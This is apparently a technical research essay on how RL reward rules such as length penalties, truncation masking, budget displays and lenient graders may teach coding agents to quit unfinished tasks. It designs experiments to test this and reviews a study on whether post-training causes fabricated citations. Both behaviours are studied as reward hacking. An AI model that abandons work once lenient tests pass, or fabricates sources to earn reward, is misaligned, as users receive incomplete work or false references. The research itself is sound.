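Suppose a coding agent is partway through a task. If it stops now, its work will pass the tests with probability 0.40. Forty more steps would raise that to 0.60, but a quarter of the runs that continue hit the limit and score zero. If a pass earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected reward for continuing is $0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.45$, slightly more than the 0.40 for stopping. A penalty of 0.002 per step would subtract 0.08 over the forty steps, lowering the expected reward for continuing to 0.37 and making stopping the better choice.

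In general, let $p_s$ be the chance of passing after stopping now, $p_c$ the chance after $k$ more steps, $\tau$ the share of continued runs that hit the limit, and $c$ the cost per step. Stopping pays when

$$p_s > (1-\tau)\,p_c - ck.$$

In the example, any cost above 0.00125 per step is enough. Other rules also shift the balance:

| Reward rule | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
|---|---:|---:|
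| 1 for a pass, 0 for anything else | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| As above, minus 0.002 per step | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, −1 for hitting the limit | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 for a pass, worth 1 percent less for each further step | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Runs that hit the limit left out of training | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A limit so high that no run reaches it | 0.40 | 0.60 |

(The last row assumes that the longest runs pass as often as the others.)

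An RL algorithm doesn't do this sum. It compares sampled runs with one another. Many current systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. A gap of 0.05 can't be seen in one group, but a small average difference can add up over many batches. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every step, which makes a batch of 8,192 responses.

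Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a tiny length penalty matter a great deal. Suppose all 16 runs in a group pass, and half of them lose 0.08 for length. The mean is 0.96 and the standard deviation 0.04, so the short runs get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A penalty of 0.0008 would give exactly the same advantages. On tasks that the agent always passes, length is the only thing left to learn from. (The *DAPO* system discards groups in which every response is correct, so this doesn't happen there.)

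The grader matters as much as the penalty. In the example, stopping now could earn 0.40 only because the tests can pass with work undone. If the grader checked every requirement, an early stop would earn nothing, and continuing would be better, at 0.37 even with the penalty. Stopping would give a higher reward only when success was unlikely. For example, an agent with a 5 percent chance of passing after 40 more steps would lose 0.08 in penalties for an expected gain of 0.05. A per-step penalty should therefore produce early stops mainly on the hardest tasks if the grader is strict, but also on tasks the agent could have finished if the grader is lenient.

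### Costs that nobody calls a length penalty

A reward can penalise each step without anyone intending it. *IncentRL* (2026) describes a navigation agent that loses points according to its distance from a target. The formula also subtracts a constant at every step until the episode ends, and the paper notes that this can favour ending sooner.

Penalties for mistakes can have the same effect on a language-model agent, because each further turn is another chance to make one. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how RL degrades the reasoning of agents, deducts 0.1 when the model's output lacks the required structure. If a reward applied that deduction to each turn with a format error, and the agent made such errors on 2 percent of turns, the expected penalty would be 0.002 per turn, the same as in the worked example. The agent could reduce its total penalty by formatting better or by taking fewer turns.

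*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on Xiaomi's open models, describes a training method that also penalises format violations and tool-call errors, but only on the segments of a run where they occur. The method then rebalances the batch by softening penalties on other tokens or giving them more of the reward. This should weaken the general pressure to do less, although the stated purpose is to keep training stable.

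Discounting is another hidden length penalty. If a reward loses 1 percent of its value per step, a pass 40 steps away is worth only 67 percent of a pass now. *RAGEN-2* avoids this by using no discount. Anyone designing a retraining experiment should list all such terms before deciding which copy has "no length term".

### Length penalties in current training

Length penalties are common because RL tends to make responses longer, which costs time and money. The version in *DAPO* begins near the limit. With $|y|$ as the response length, $L_{\max}$ as the limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ as the width of the penalty zone, it adds

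$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \frac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}$$

to the reward within the zone, nothing below it, and −1 above the limit. The limit was 20,480 tokens and the zone 4,096 tokens wide, so the penalty started at 16,384. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens would earn 0.5 instead of 1. Since a wrong answer of that length would also lose 0.5, the penalty favours finishing sooner whether or not the answer is right.

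*MiMo-V2.6* penalises length only in successful runs. In each group with a high enough pass rate, it takes a chosen percentile of the successful runs' lengths as a reference and deducts points from successful runs that exceed it by more than a set tolerance. With a reference of 10,000 tokens, a tolerance of 20 percent and the full deduction at double the reference, a successful run of 12,000 tokens loses nothing and one of 20,000 loses the full amount. According to the paper, the penalty improved generalisation and curbed rapid growth in length.

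This design gives an agent no reason to abandon a task it is going to fail, because failed runs aren't penalized for length. But the reference length comes from the agent's own runs, so it falls as they get shorter. If the tolerance were zero and the reference were the median, about half of the successful runs would always count as too long. With a lenient grader, the pressure to shorten runs could continue well after the agent had cut everything unnecessary.

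The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions training at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot AI gave each problem a token budget during RL, and a run that exceeded it received a reward of −1. Moonshot first trained a version with a large budget, then lowered the budget to obtain versions that use fewer tokens. Training at three effort levels in three domains produced nine models, which served as teachers for the released one.

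How strongly the −1 for exceeding the budget favours stopping depends on the score for an ordinary failure. If a failure also earns −1, exceeding the budget is no worse than submitting a wrong answer. If a failure earns 0, an agent near its budget does better to submit a hopeless answer than to continue and risk the −1.

Other parts of the recipe discourage early stopping. Neurohive reports that on one class of agent tasks, the reward depends on the final state of the environment, not on the agent's report of completion. A second, hidden verifier tests the work on cases the agent can't see, which makes it harder to earn points by stopping when the visible tests pass. The average number of tool calls also rose as Moonshot used more compute for RL. The penalty evidently didn't make runs shorter overall, but an agent can take more steps on average and still quit a few tasks too soon.

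The final Kimi K3 could also have learned to stop early through distillation. It generated its own responses, and its training rewarded each token by comparing the teacher's probability with the student's. If a low-budget teacher had learned to stop early, the student would be rewarded for stopping where that teacher stops, without anyone scoring the student's work. Devoto and colleagues conjecture that penalties taught Kimi K3 to use fewer tokens. Testing this properly would require retraining both the teacher and the student.

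### What happens to runs that hit the limit

A length limit can affect stopping even if the reward has no length term. A truncated run contains no stop event, so penalising it makes each of its choices to continue less probable and the alternatives at those points, including stopping, more probable.

*DAPO* penalised truncated responses by default. Masking them instead, which leaves them out of the update, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 30 to 36 percent. Later adding the penalty zone and one other change raised it to 41 percent. *DAPO* tested these techniques by adding them one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

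A plausible reason for the gain is that a limit cuts off sound work as well as rambling. *Part I* (2025), the first part of a study of RL techniques for reasoning, warns that truncation can label coherent reasoning as wrong simply because it hasn't reached its answer, particularly early in training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested masking at several limits, and the result depended on the limit. At 8,000 tokens, masking stabilised training and improved performance. At 32,000, the model did better without it and wrote shorter answers, with the clearest gains in coding. Perhaps fewer of the responses that ran past 32,000 tokens were on their way to a correct answer. (*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* notes that an earlier project, Skywork-OR1, saw no clear benefit from masking at 8,000 tokens.)

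Masking can also teach a model to go on for too long, because a wrong answer that stops is penalized but one that never stops is not. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, found that masking made output length rise rapidly, and scored truncated responses as wrong instead. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the options in a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Masking produced the longest responses and *DAPO*'s penalty zone the shortest, but neither improved performance in this comparison.

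These results are good evidence that the treatment of truncated runs changes how long a model writes. They are weaker evidence about early stops, because they come from single answers to short problems and measure length rather than whether the model left work unfinished.

Even with masking, truncated runs could spoil an experiment on stopping if they still count towards the group's mean reward. Suppose 4 of 16 runs hit the limit, and 6 of the remaining 12 pass. The mean reward of the finished runs is 0.5. If the experimenter masks the truncated runs but counts them as zeros in the group's mean, that mean is 0.375, and the finished runs are 0.125 above it on average. Training would then favour finishing as such, even though the truncated runs contribute nothing directly. To remove that incentive, the experimenter has to leave them out of the group's mean and standard deviation as well.

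### Why RL can also lengthen responses

The original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token of a response with $|o_i|$ tokens therefore gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}.$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) analyses the effect of dividing each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. Short correct answers are reinforced more per token than long ones, which favours brevity, but long wrong answers are penalised less per token than short ones. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. The model can thus learn to write longer answers when it is wrong, even though the reward does not depend on length.

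The direction of the effect should depend on how often the agent succeeds. Easy tasks produce many correct runs, and training reinforces the short ones most strongly, which could make the agent stop sooner. Most runs on hard tasks fail, and training penalizes each token more heavily in a run that fails early than in one that fails late, so the same algorithm could make the agent stop later on those tasks.

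*DAPO* gives every token in the batch the same weight, so a long response has more influence than a short one. It reports that the original averaging, which divided by each response's length, failed to penalise repetition and gibberish in very long responses, and that length and randomness grew unhealthily as a result. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removes the division by response length altogether.

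Readers couldn't tell from scores alone which version a developer had used. In *VL Norm*, average accuracy over two tasks and two model sizes was 0.680 with GRPO's averaging, 0.672 with *DAPO*'s and 0.662 with the undivided version. An experimenter should therefore keep this setting the same in every copy, or make it the only change.

### Collapse into short answers

A strong enough length penalty can train a model to give bad short answers. *ExpThink* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, varied the reward for answers that were correct but too long. When that reward was zero, the same as for a wrong answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to give very short answers and lost accuracy, as expected. If a short guess is right 10 percent of the time and a long answer 70 percent, the guess still earns more on average when the long answer earns nothing.

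The fix was to give long correct answers some reward. A reward of 0.3 recovered part of the accuracy, and *ExpThink* uses a higher one by default. At 0.7, most benchmark scores were 2 to 7 points above those at the default, but one fell by 2.9 points and responses were over 50 percent longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different penalty. At the strongest setting, responses became much shorter but performance improved little over the base model. As the penalty weakened, length grew smoothly, while performance rose and then levelled off.

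A dose-response pattern is stronger evidence than a single comparison. If early stops rise steadily across three penalty strengths while the rest of the training stays the same, random variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation.

The same thing could happen to an agent that works in many steps, and it would be hard to undo. Suppose every run in a group stops immediately and fails. All of them get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO*'s system would discard the group. The model can't learn that continuing is better unless some run happens to continue and succeed.

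Agent training can collapse even when the agents don't stop early. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents on runs of more than 75 tool-using turns. Training made their choices increasingly predictable, until further updates brought little improvement and the agents repeated a narrow set of searches. They could still produce long runs with many tool calls. Small changes in per-turn probabilities compound over a long run, as small per-turn chances of stopping do. An agent that takes its favourite action 98 percent of the time follows the same path through 75 turns in about 22 percent of runs. At 99.5 percent, it does so in about 69 percent of runs.

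The remedy in *Long-MDR* was to return to a saved checkpoint, restore the optimiser's state as well as the weights, and resume training with a larger bonus for varied choices and a lower learning rate. The same remedy might rescue an agent that has collapsed into stopping, by making it sample some longer runs again. But if the reward really does favour stopping, those longer runs would score worse and the agent would collapse again.

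A rule that ends training automatically can hide a collapse from the experimenter. *RAGEN-2* stops training when reward variance stays below 10 percent of its early level for five iterations, or when success stays below 1 percent for five evaluations. This saves compute, but a copy that has learned to quit immediately would probably trigger the rule. Its final checkpoint would then have had less training than the others. A study of stopping should train all copies for the same number of updates, or compare them at the last update they all reached.

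### The copies to train

A basic experiment on reward needs five versions of the training:

| Version | Reward | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| No length term | 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or a truncated run | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| Length penalty | The same, minus 0.002 per step | A direct payment for brevity |
| Truncated runs masked | The same, with truncated runs left out | The zero for hitting the limit |
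| Larger limit | The same, with twice as many steps allowed | The effect of the limit itself |
| Random reward | A coin flip for every run, truncated or not | RL regardless of what it rewards |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a checkpoint that can already use the tools and completes some of the tasks.
2. Make several copies for each version of the training, each with its own random seed.
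3. Train all of them on the same tasks, in the same order and for the same number of updates.
4. Save each copy at regular intervals.
5. Give every saved copy the same half-finished runs to continue, with ample room and no budget display, and estimate the stop hazard while work remains.

If the penalty raises the stop hazard and masking or a larger limit lowers it, the reward is affecting stopping as the arithmetic predicts. If masking has no effect but a larger limit reduces early stops, the agent may have needed to see long runs succeed, which masking can't provide because it removes unfinished runs without letting them finish.

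Every copy has to take the same test under the same limit. Otherwise, a copy with a larger limit could differ from the others only because it could continue for longer. The test should also include kinds of tasks that none of the copies trained on. A penalty that teaches an agent to finish simple bug fixes quickly is working as intended, but the test should show whether the agent then also abandons a week-long migration.

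Each change has side effects. When a quarter of runs are truncated, masking them leaves the model a quarter fewer runs to learn from. Sampling extra runs to replace them would favour tasks that the agent finishes quickly. A larger limit means more tokens in each update. The experimenter can at least measure these differences, check whether early stops vary with them, and compare copies of the model that have reached the same success rate.

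Two copies of a model trained in exactly the same way can behave differently, so a difference between two versions may be due to chance. Suppose early-stop rates vary between such copies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With four copies per version, the two versions' average rates must differ by about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 percent level. Running each copy on ten thousand test tasks doesn't lower that threshold, because it only measures the same four copies more precisely.

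### Why a random reward can change behaviour

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that random rewards raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 21 points on a set of maths problems, even though the rewards had no connection with what the model did. Correct rewards raised it by about 29 points. Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo models in the same study.

The explanation in *Spurious Rewards* involves clipping, a rule that limits how far each batch can move a token's probability. *DAPO* gives examples for the usual limit of 20 percent in either direction. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 has any effect. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes, so likely tokens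 become even likelier.

In effect, training strengthened what the model already tended to do. The Qwen model often reasoned by writing code, which correlated with correct answers, and random rewards made it do so more often. When *Spurious Rewards* removed the effect of clipping, the consistent gains disappeared.

The same thing could happen to stopping. If an agent usually stops once it has written "the core features now work", random rewards could make it stop there nearly every time, even though the rewards didn't depend on whether it stopped. If it rarely stops there, random rewards should make it stop even less often, since continuing is then the likely choice. Comparing the other copies only with the original checkpoint would mix this effect with the effect of the reward, so comparing them with the randomly rewarded copies helps to separate the two.

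In the random-reward control, the coin flip must also set the reward for truncated runs, because scoring those as zero would still favour stopping. A better version shuffles the real rewards among the runs in each group, which preserves the number of high and low scores and removes only their connection with behaviour. It also helps to train a few random-reward copies without clipping. If their hazard stays where it started while the clipped copies' hazard moves, clipping is probably responsible. All other versions must share the same clipping limits, since these differ between systems. *DAPO*'s system, for example, raises the upper limit to 28 percent.

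### Changing the examples

To test for inherited stopping, experimenters change the supervised examples and leave out RL. In *LongWriter*, Bai and colleagues found that removing long examples lowered the maximum output length. When they added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the training data, the models could write more than 10,000 words.

So the earlier limit on output length wasn't a lack of ability, and supervised examples don't appear to be the only way past it. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained a base model to write very long texts by RL, with rewards for length, quality and structure and no supervised long examples. This result doesn't show what caused the limit, since a reward can also change a habit learned from examples.

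An agent version could change where the training examples end while keeping the actions the same. The experimenter would train one copy of the model on whole successful runs of varying lengths. For a second copy, the experimenter would split each run at the midpoint into two examples. The first example would contain the first half of the run, followed by a closing summary. The second example would include the first half only as context and train the model on the remaining actions. The second copy would therefore also train on a stop halfway through every run.

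At each midpoint, this copy is trained on one example of stopping and one of continuing, so imitation alone should make it stop there about half the time. Testing it on new tasks would show what it learned from these examples. If the split always comes after 100 turns, the copy might learn to stop after 100 turns, however much work remains. If the split always comes when half the requirements are met, the copy might learn to stop once half are met. Training one copy on each kind of split would distinguish a habit of stopping after a set number of turns from a habit of leaving work unfinished.

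A smaller change keeps the examples identical but does not train the model on the closing message and stop token. If the model then stops early less often, it was learning to stop early from the endings it imitated. The model may also lose its ability to finish properly, so the test should include completed runs, in which stopping is correct.

### From a possible cause to the actual one

Small experiments of this kind are practical, but their runs are much shorter than those in which the behaviour they are meant to explain occurs. *RAGEN-2*, an example of the usual scale, trained a 3-billion-parameter model for up to 400 iterations of 128 runs each, or 51,200 runs. In its interactive games, a run lasted at most five turns. Runs this short can show that a per-step penalty makes an agent quit sooner, but not that it creates a habit of stopping after 200 turns. Longer runs need far more compute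 per update and give less information per token, because one score at the end has to cover hundreds of decisions.

The results may also depend on the starting model and the tasks. *Spurious Rewards* found large effects in one model family and little in others. Masking helped at one limit and hurt at another. A result from one model on one kind of task therefore may not hold for agents in general. Short training can miss an effect, because a hazard that rises by 0.1 percentage points in 400 updates could rise by several points in 10,000.

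As with the RL-Zero checkpoints, even a perfect experiment on an open model would show only that a reward can cause early stopping, not that it did so in a particular commercial model. Kimi K3 was trained with a budget penalty, which makes reward-learned stopping more plausible. But its supervised examples included agent runs from earlier Kimi models, so it could have learned to stop early from those instead. Moonshot could settle the question by retraining Kimi K3 without the penalty, but outsiders can't because Moonshot released the weights without the training data.

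Experimenters can narrow the gap without repeating the whole training by testing whether a length limit leaves a recognisable mark, such as a rise in the stop hazard just below it. They can train copies of an open model with limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and check whether the rise moves with the limit. If it does, a similar rise at the known training limit of a released model would be fairly specific evidence that its RL caused the stops, provided that its supervised examples don't end at the same length.

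## Combining the designs in one study

To find out whether RL taught an agent to react to budget notices, an experimenter has to vary the context and the checkpoint in the same study. A prompt experiment on the finished agent can't show where the reaction came from, and a comparison of checkpoints without notices would miss it.

### Expected results under each design

The table below compares four explanations. A habit is a tendency to stop early whatever the context, and a reaction is a tendency to stop early when some trigger is present, such as a display showing a low remaining budget. Cells in the same row that share a letter have the same expected result, so the design in that row can't distinguish between those explanations.

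| Design | Inherited habit | Reward-learned habit | Reaction learned before RL | Reaction taught by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, trigger added | No change (a) | No change (a) | More stops (b) | More stops (b) |
| Finished model, stated reason removed | Still stops (a) | Still stops (a) | Fewer stops, if the reason names the trigger (b) | Fewer stops, if the reason names the trigger (b) |
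| Checkpoints, trigger absent | Stops common before RL | Stops rise at RL | Stops rare throughout (a) | Stops rare throughout (a) |
| Checkpoints, trigger present | Stops common before RL (a) | Stops rise at RL (b) | Stops common before RL (a) | Stops rise at RL (b) |
| Effect of the trigger before and after RL | None at either point (a) | None at either point (a) | Similar at both | Appears or grows at RL |
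| States from the RL checkpoint patched into its parent | Little to transfer (a) | Raises stopping with or without the trigger | Little to transfer (a) | Raises stopping only with the trigger |
| RL repeated without the payment for stopping | No change (a) | Fewer stops | No change (a) | Weaker reaction |
| SFT repeated with different endings | Fewer stops, if SFT taught the habit | No change (a) | Weaker reaction, if SFT taught it | No change (a) |

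Every row has at least one match, so no single design can separate all four explanations. But an experimenter can separate them by measuring the rate of early stops before and after RL, each time with and without the trigger. An inherited habit gives a high rate in all four conditions, while a reward-learned habit gives a high rate only after RL, with or without the trigger. A reaction learned before RL gives a high rate whenever the trigger is present, and one taught by reward gives a high rate only after RL with the trigger present.

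Each of these cases assumes a single cause, but a real model could easily have both an inherited habit and a reward-taught reaction. The experimenter then has to estimate how much each contributes.

### A model of the stopping rate

Let $p$ be the probability that checkpoint $k$ stops early when it continues saved run $i$ with context version $c$ and budget display $d$. A suitable model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + S_k + C_c + D_d + (SC)_{kc} + (SD)_{kd} + u_i.$$

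The terms are easiest to interpret against a reference condition, such as the SFT checkpoint with a short context and no display:

- $\alpha$ is the log-odds of an early stop in the reference condition, on a typical task.
- $S_k$, the stage effect, is the change from using checkpoint $k$ instead, still with a short context and no display. A reward-learned habit would appear here.
- $C_c$, the context effect, is what a longer version of the same history adds at the SFT checkpoint.
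- $D_d$, the budget-display effect, is what the display adds at the SFT checkpoint.
- $(SC)_{kc}$ is how much more (or less) the longer context adds at checkpoint $k$ than at SFT.
- $(SD)_{kd}$ is the same comparison for the display. A reaction taught during RL would appear here or in $(SC)_{kc}$.
- $u_i$, the task effect, allows some tasks to produce more early stops than others under every condition.

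The same statistical model can describe the stop hazard if the experimenter fits it to individual turns and adds a term for the work remaining. A study of several language model families also needs family effects. The effect of the display may differ between tasks and families, and further terms can represent these differences if the study includes enough tasks and families.

Whether an interaction appears can depend on whether effects are measured in log-odds or percentage points. If a display raises early stops from 2 to 5 percent before RL and from 20 to 39 percent after it, it adds 3 percentage points before and 19 after. But it multiplies the odds of stopping by about 2.6 both times, so $(SD)_{kd}$ is about zero. RL has made stopping more common overall, so the same shift in log-odds changes the outcome of more runs. Experimenters should therefore report both scales.

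### An invented example

The following percentages are made up. They assume that RL started directly from the SFT checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Early stops, display hidden | Early stops, display shown | Added by the display |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| After RL | 22% | 50% | 28 points |

RL seems to have had almost no effect with the display hidden, raising early stops by only 2 points. With the display shown, it raised them by 25. The display adds 5 points before RL and 28 after, and this 23-point difference suggests that RL taught the model to react to the display. The result also holds in log-odds, since the display multiplies the odds of stopping by 1.3 before RL and by 3.5 after.

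Averaging the two checkpoints would give a display effect of 16.5 points, which describes neither checkpoint. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the 95 percent interval for the 23-point difference would be about 6 to 40 points. This interval excludes zero but leaves the size of the difference very uncertain.

To confirm that the reward, rather than RL training in general, caused the reaction, the experimenter should repeat RL from the SFT checkpoint with a reward that no longer favors wrapping up after a notice. The prompts, notices and number of updates stay the same, but the harness extends the budget whenever it runs out, and the grader gives no reward for stopping before the required work is done. The experimenter then compares the resulting models with several copies trained with the original reward. If the display adds about 28 points in the original-reward copies but only about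 5 in the changed-reward ones, the original reward was responsible for the reaction.

If it adds 28 points in both, something else in the stage produced the reaction. A version with shuffled rewards would show whether RL strengthens the reaction regardless of which behaviour is rewarded. Another version could keep the original reward but remove the notices from training. If the reaction still grew, RL would have made the model more responsive to such messages in general, because it would not have been trained on these particular ones.

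### How many runs the study needs

To compare two early-stop rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For 30 against 45 percent, this gives about 160 per arm, or 320 in total.

An interaction of the same size needs roughly twice as many runs per cell. If the rate is 30 percent in three cells and 45 percent in the fourth, the display adds nothing before RL and 15 points after. The estimate contains the random error of four percentages instead of two, so each cell needs about 300 runs, and the four cells about 1,200. This agrees with Byar's rule, quoted in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), that a two-way interaction has four times the variance of a main effect and a three-way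 interaction has sixteen times. Testing whether RL changed the display's effect only in long contexts involves a three-way interaction, and detecting one of 15 points would take about 600 runs in each of eight cells.

Testing several effects together increases the required sample size further. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) gives an example from research on racial discrimination in access to justice, where 720 observations gave 80 percent power for two main effects and their interaction when each test had its own error rate. Limiting the chance of a false positive across all the tests raised the requirement to 1,056.

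A small study can also miss an interaction that matters. The review of clinical trials recounts an objection by the statistician Neyman, who constructed a case in which a real interaction wasn't significant and the effects in the separate cells were quite different from the averages. An experimenter who drops a non-significant $(SD)_{kd}$ from the model and reports one average display effect would make the mistake he described.

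### Why repeated runs of one task are not independent

These numbers assume independent runs, but eight attempts at the same task aren't eight independent pieces of evidence about tasks in general. If the task's visible tests pass with half the work undone, the agent may stop early in all eight. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. With $m$ runs per task and an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, $N$ runs contain about as much information as

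$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

The loss can be large. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, ran its baseline agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed results. The variance within tasks was about a third of what a formula for independent runs predicts, which implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.66. At that value, if the 160 runs above were eight attempts at each of 20 tasks, they would carry only about as much information as 28 independent runs. This correlation is for task success, and early stopping may be more or less consistent, so a pilot study should estimate the correlation for stopping.

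If each task has the same number of runs, pooling every run gives the same average as averaging within each task first. But pooling gives the wrong standard error, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) demonstrates. More runs per task make the estimates for those tasks more precise without adding tasks.

Using the same tasks in every condition recovers much of the loss, because a task that always ends in an early stop does so with or without the display and cancels out of the comparison. In the coding evaluation, the standard deviation of a difference between two arms on the same tasks was 1.44 percentage points, whereas the formula for independent runs would give about 2.5. But the 1.44 figure applies only to those 128 tasks. If the display's effect varies from task to task, estimating its average takes many tasks, and for most budgets 300 tasks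 with one run per cell would be better than 30 tasks with ten.

Likewise, thousands of runs on one model's checkpoints can show precisely what RL did to that model, but they provide little evidence about RL's effects in other model families.

### Training stage and prompt in a study of fake citations

The closest published design is in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which tested whether post-training makes models fabricate citations and whether asking for sources makes this worse. Naboulsi pre-registered the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

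Twelve checkpoints answered 900 questions on US case law, academic research and medicine. The checkpoints were the base, SFT, DPO and final stages of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Some questions asked for well-known works, some asked for obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. Each checkpoint answered every question with four prompts: the bare question, one that asked for at least two academic citations, one that said admitting uncertainty is better than guessing, and one that asked for at least three paragraphs but didn't mention sources. This produced 43,200 answers. A program and then a judge model checked whether the cited works existed.

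Asking for citations had opposite effects before and after post-training. Among the base models, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent. Among the post-trained checkpoints, it rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent. The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points, which corresponds to the 23 points in the invented example. When asked for a long answer, the post-trained checkpoints produced fabrications in 45.5 percent of their answers, so length explains a small part of the rise.

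The rate was low in the base models because they rarely cited anything, so it doesn't reflect honesty. Only 5.3 percent of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76 percent for its final version.

Three more checkpoints, added later, weakened part of the result. Qwen2.5-72B's base model fabricated citations in 47.8 percent of its answers to bare questions and 71.7 percent when asked for sources, much like a post-trained model. The interaction across fifteen checkpoints was still 41.5 points, but on the log-odds scale it shrank from an odds ratio of about 102 to 6.8, because the original base models' rate had been close to zero. A very large odds ratio in a stopping study is suspect for the same reason if the base model almost never stops.

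Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure works, where an honest answer is hardest. Fabrication rose steeply, but not especially on those questions. With only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints, the study had 73 percent power to detect the predicted interaction, despite its 43,200 answers. With 15 checkpoints, the power was 83 percent and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, which is better evidence against the prediction.

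Measurement errors affected the interaction too. The checking program had accepted many fabricated citations as real, and answers to the citation prompt were the most prone to this error. Correcting it raised the interaction from 33.5 to 47.8 points. However, in a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the citations that the correcting judge labeled fabricated were not fabricated. In a study of stopping, a program that inspects the final files should be more accurate, but the experimenter should still check that it makes the same errors with and without a budget display.

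Naboulsi doesn't claim to have shown that a reward caused the fabrication. Post-trained models may instead be complying with requests for sources even when they can't meet them. A simple preference model trained on features such as the number of citations preferred the post-trained answer in 86 percent of pairs, almost entirely because that answer contained more citations. A reward of this kind could therefore encourage fabrication, but proving that it did would require changing the reward in training.

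To adapt this design to stopping, an experimenter would replace the citation prompts with budget displays and the request for length with a placebo notice. The main analysis would also have to separate the training stages, because Naboulsi's 47.8-point figure combines SFT, DPO and final checkpoints into one post-trained group, and most of the overall rise in fabrication had already occurred at SFT. Instead of collecting one answer per question, the experimenter would have to continue each saved run several times.

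Adjusting for run length would be a mistake. A budget display shortens runs by making the agent stop, so the adjustment would remove part of the display's effect. The same problem arose when Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-checkpoint result for the number of citations. The odds ratio fell from 6.8 to 2.3, but the prompt itself increases the number of citations, so the adjustment removed part of the prompt's effect.

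It would also help to copy the rule that Naboulsi set for interpreting the length comparison. Reviewers rejected an early draft that would have kept the hypothesis whatever the result, and the final version named a result that would count against it. For stopping, the experimenter could commit to dropping the claim that reward taught the reaction if the display's effect grows by less than, say, 5 points after RL.

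### Training stage and visible history in *COOPSHIFT*

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, crossed training stage with the amount of history in the context. They tested a base, an SFT and a later "Aligned" checkpoint from each of seven model families. Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in games where each player gains by being selfish or risks losing by cooperating. The players saw either the last two rounds or the last forty.

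Across the six two-action games, the longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in the base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 in the Aligned checkpoints. In six of the seven families, the drop was larger after SFT than in the base model. From SFT to Aligned, the drop grew by an average of 2.8 points, which wasn't distinguishable from zero.

The Aligned checkpoint in that last comparison came from DPO in four families and from RL in three, so the comparison isn't a test of RL. The drop grew by 0.5, 4.1 and 8.8 points in the three RL families, while in the DPO families the change ranged from a 6.9-point increase to a 4.6-point decrease. Three families are too few to separate the effect of RL from other differences between models.

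A closer look at one family, Nemotron-Cascade, shows how misleading it could be to treat RL as a single stage. It has five RL checkpoints in a row, each trained on a different kind of task:

| Checkpoint | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible | Cooperation, 40 rounds visible | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 60.9% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
| SFT | 56.4% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| RL on human preferences | 58.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
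| RL on following instructions | 67.6% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| RL on maths | 69.1% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| RL on code | 63.1% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| RL on software engineering | 64.7% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

RL on human preferences nearly doubled the effect of a longer history, and the next RL stage undid most of the increase. The final checkpoint cooperates about as often as the base model when forty rounds are visible, but the longer history affects it more. A study of stopping that compared only the SFT and final checkpoints could similarly miss an effect that one RL stage added and a later one removed.

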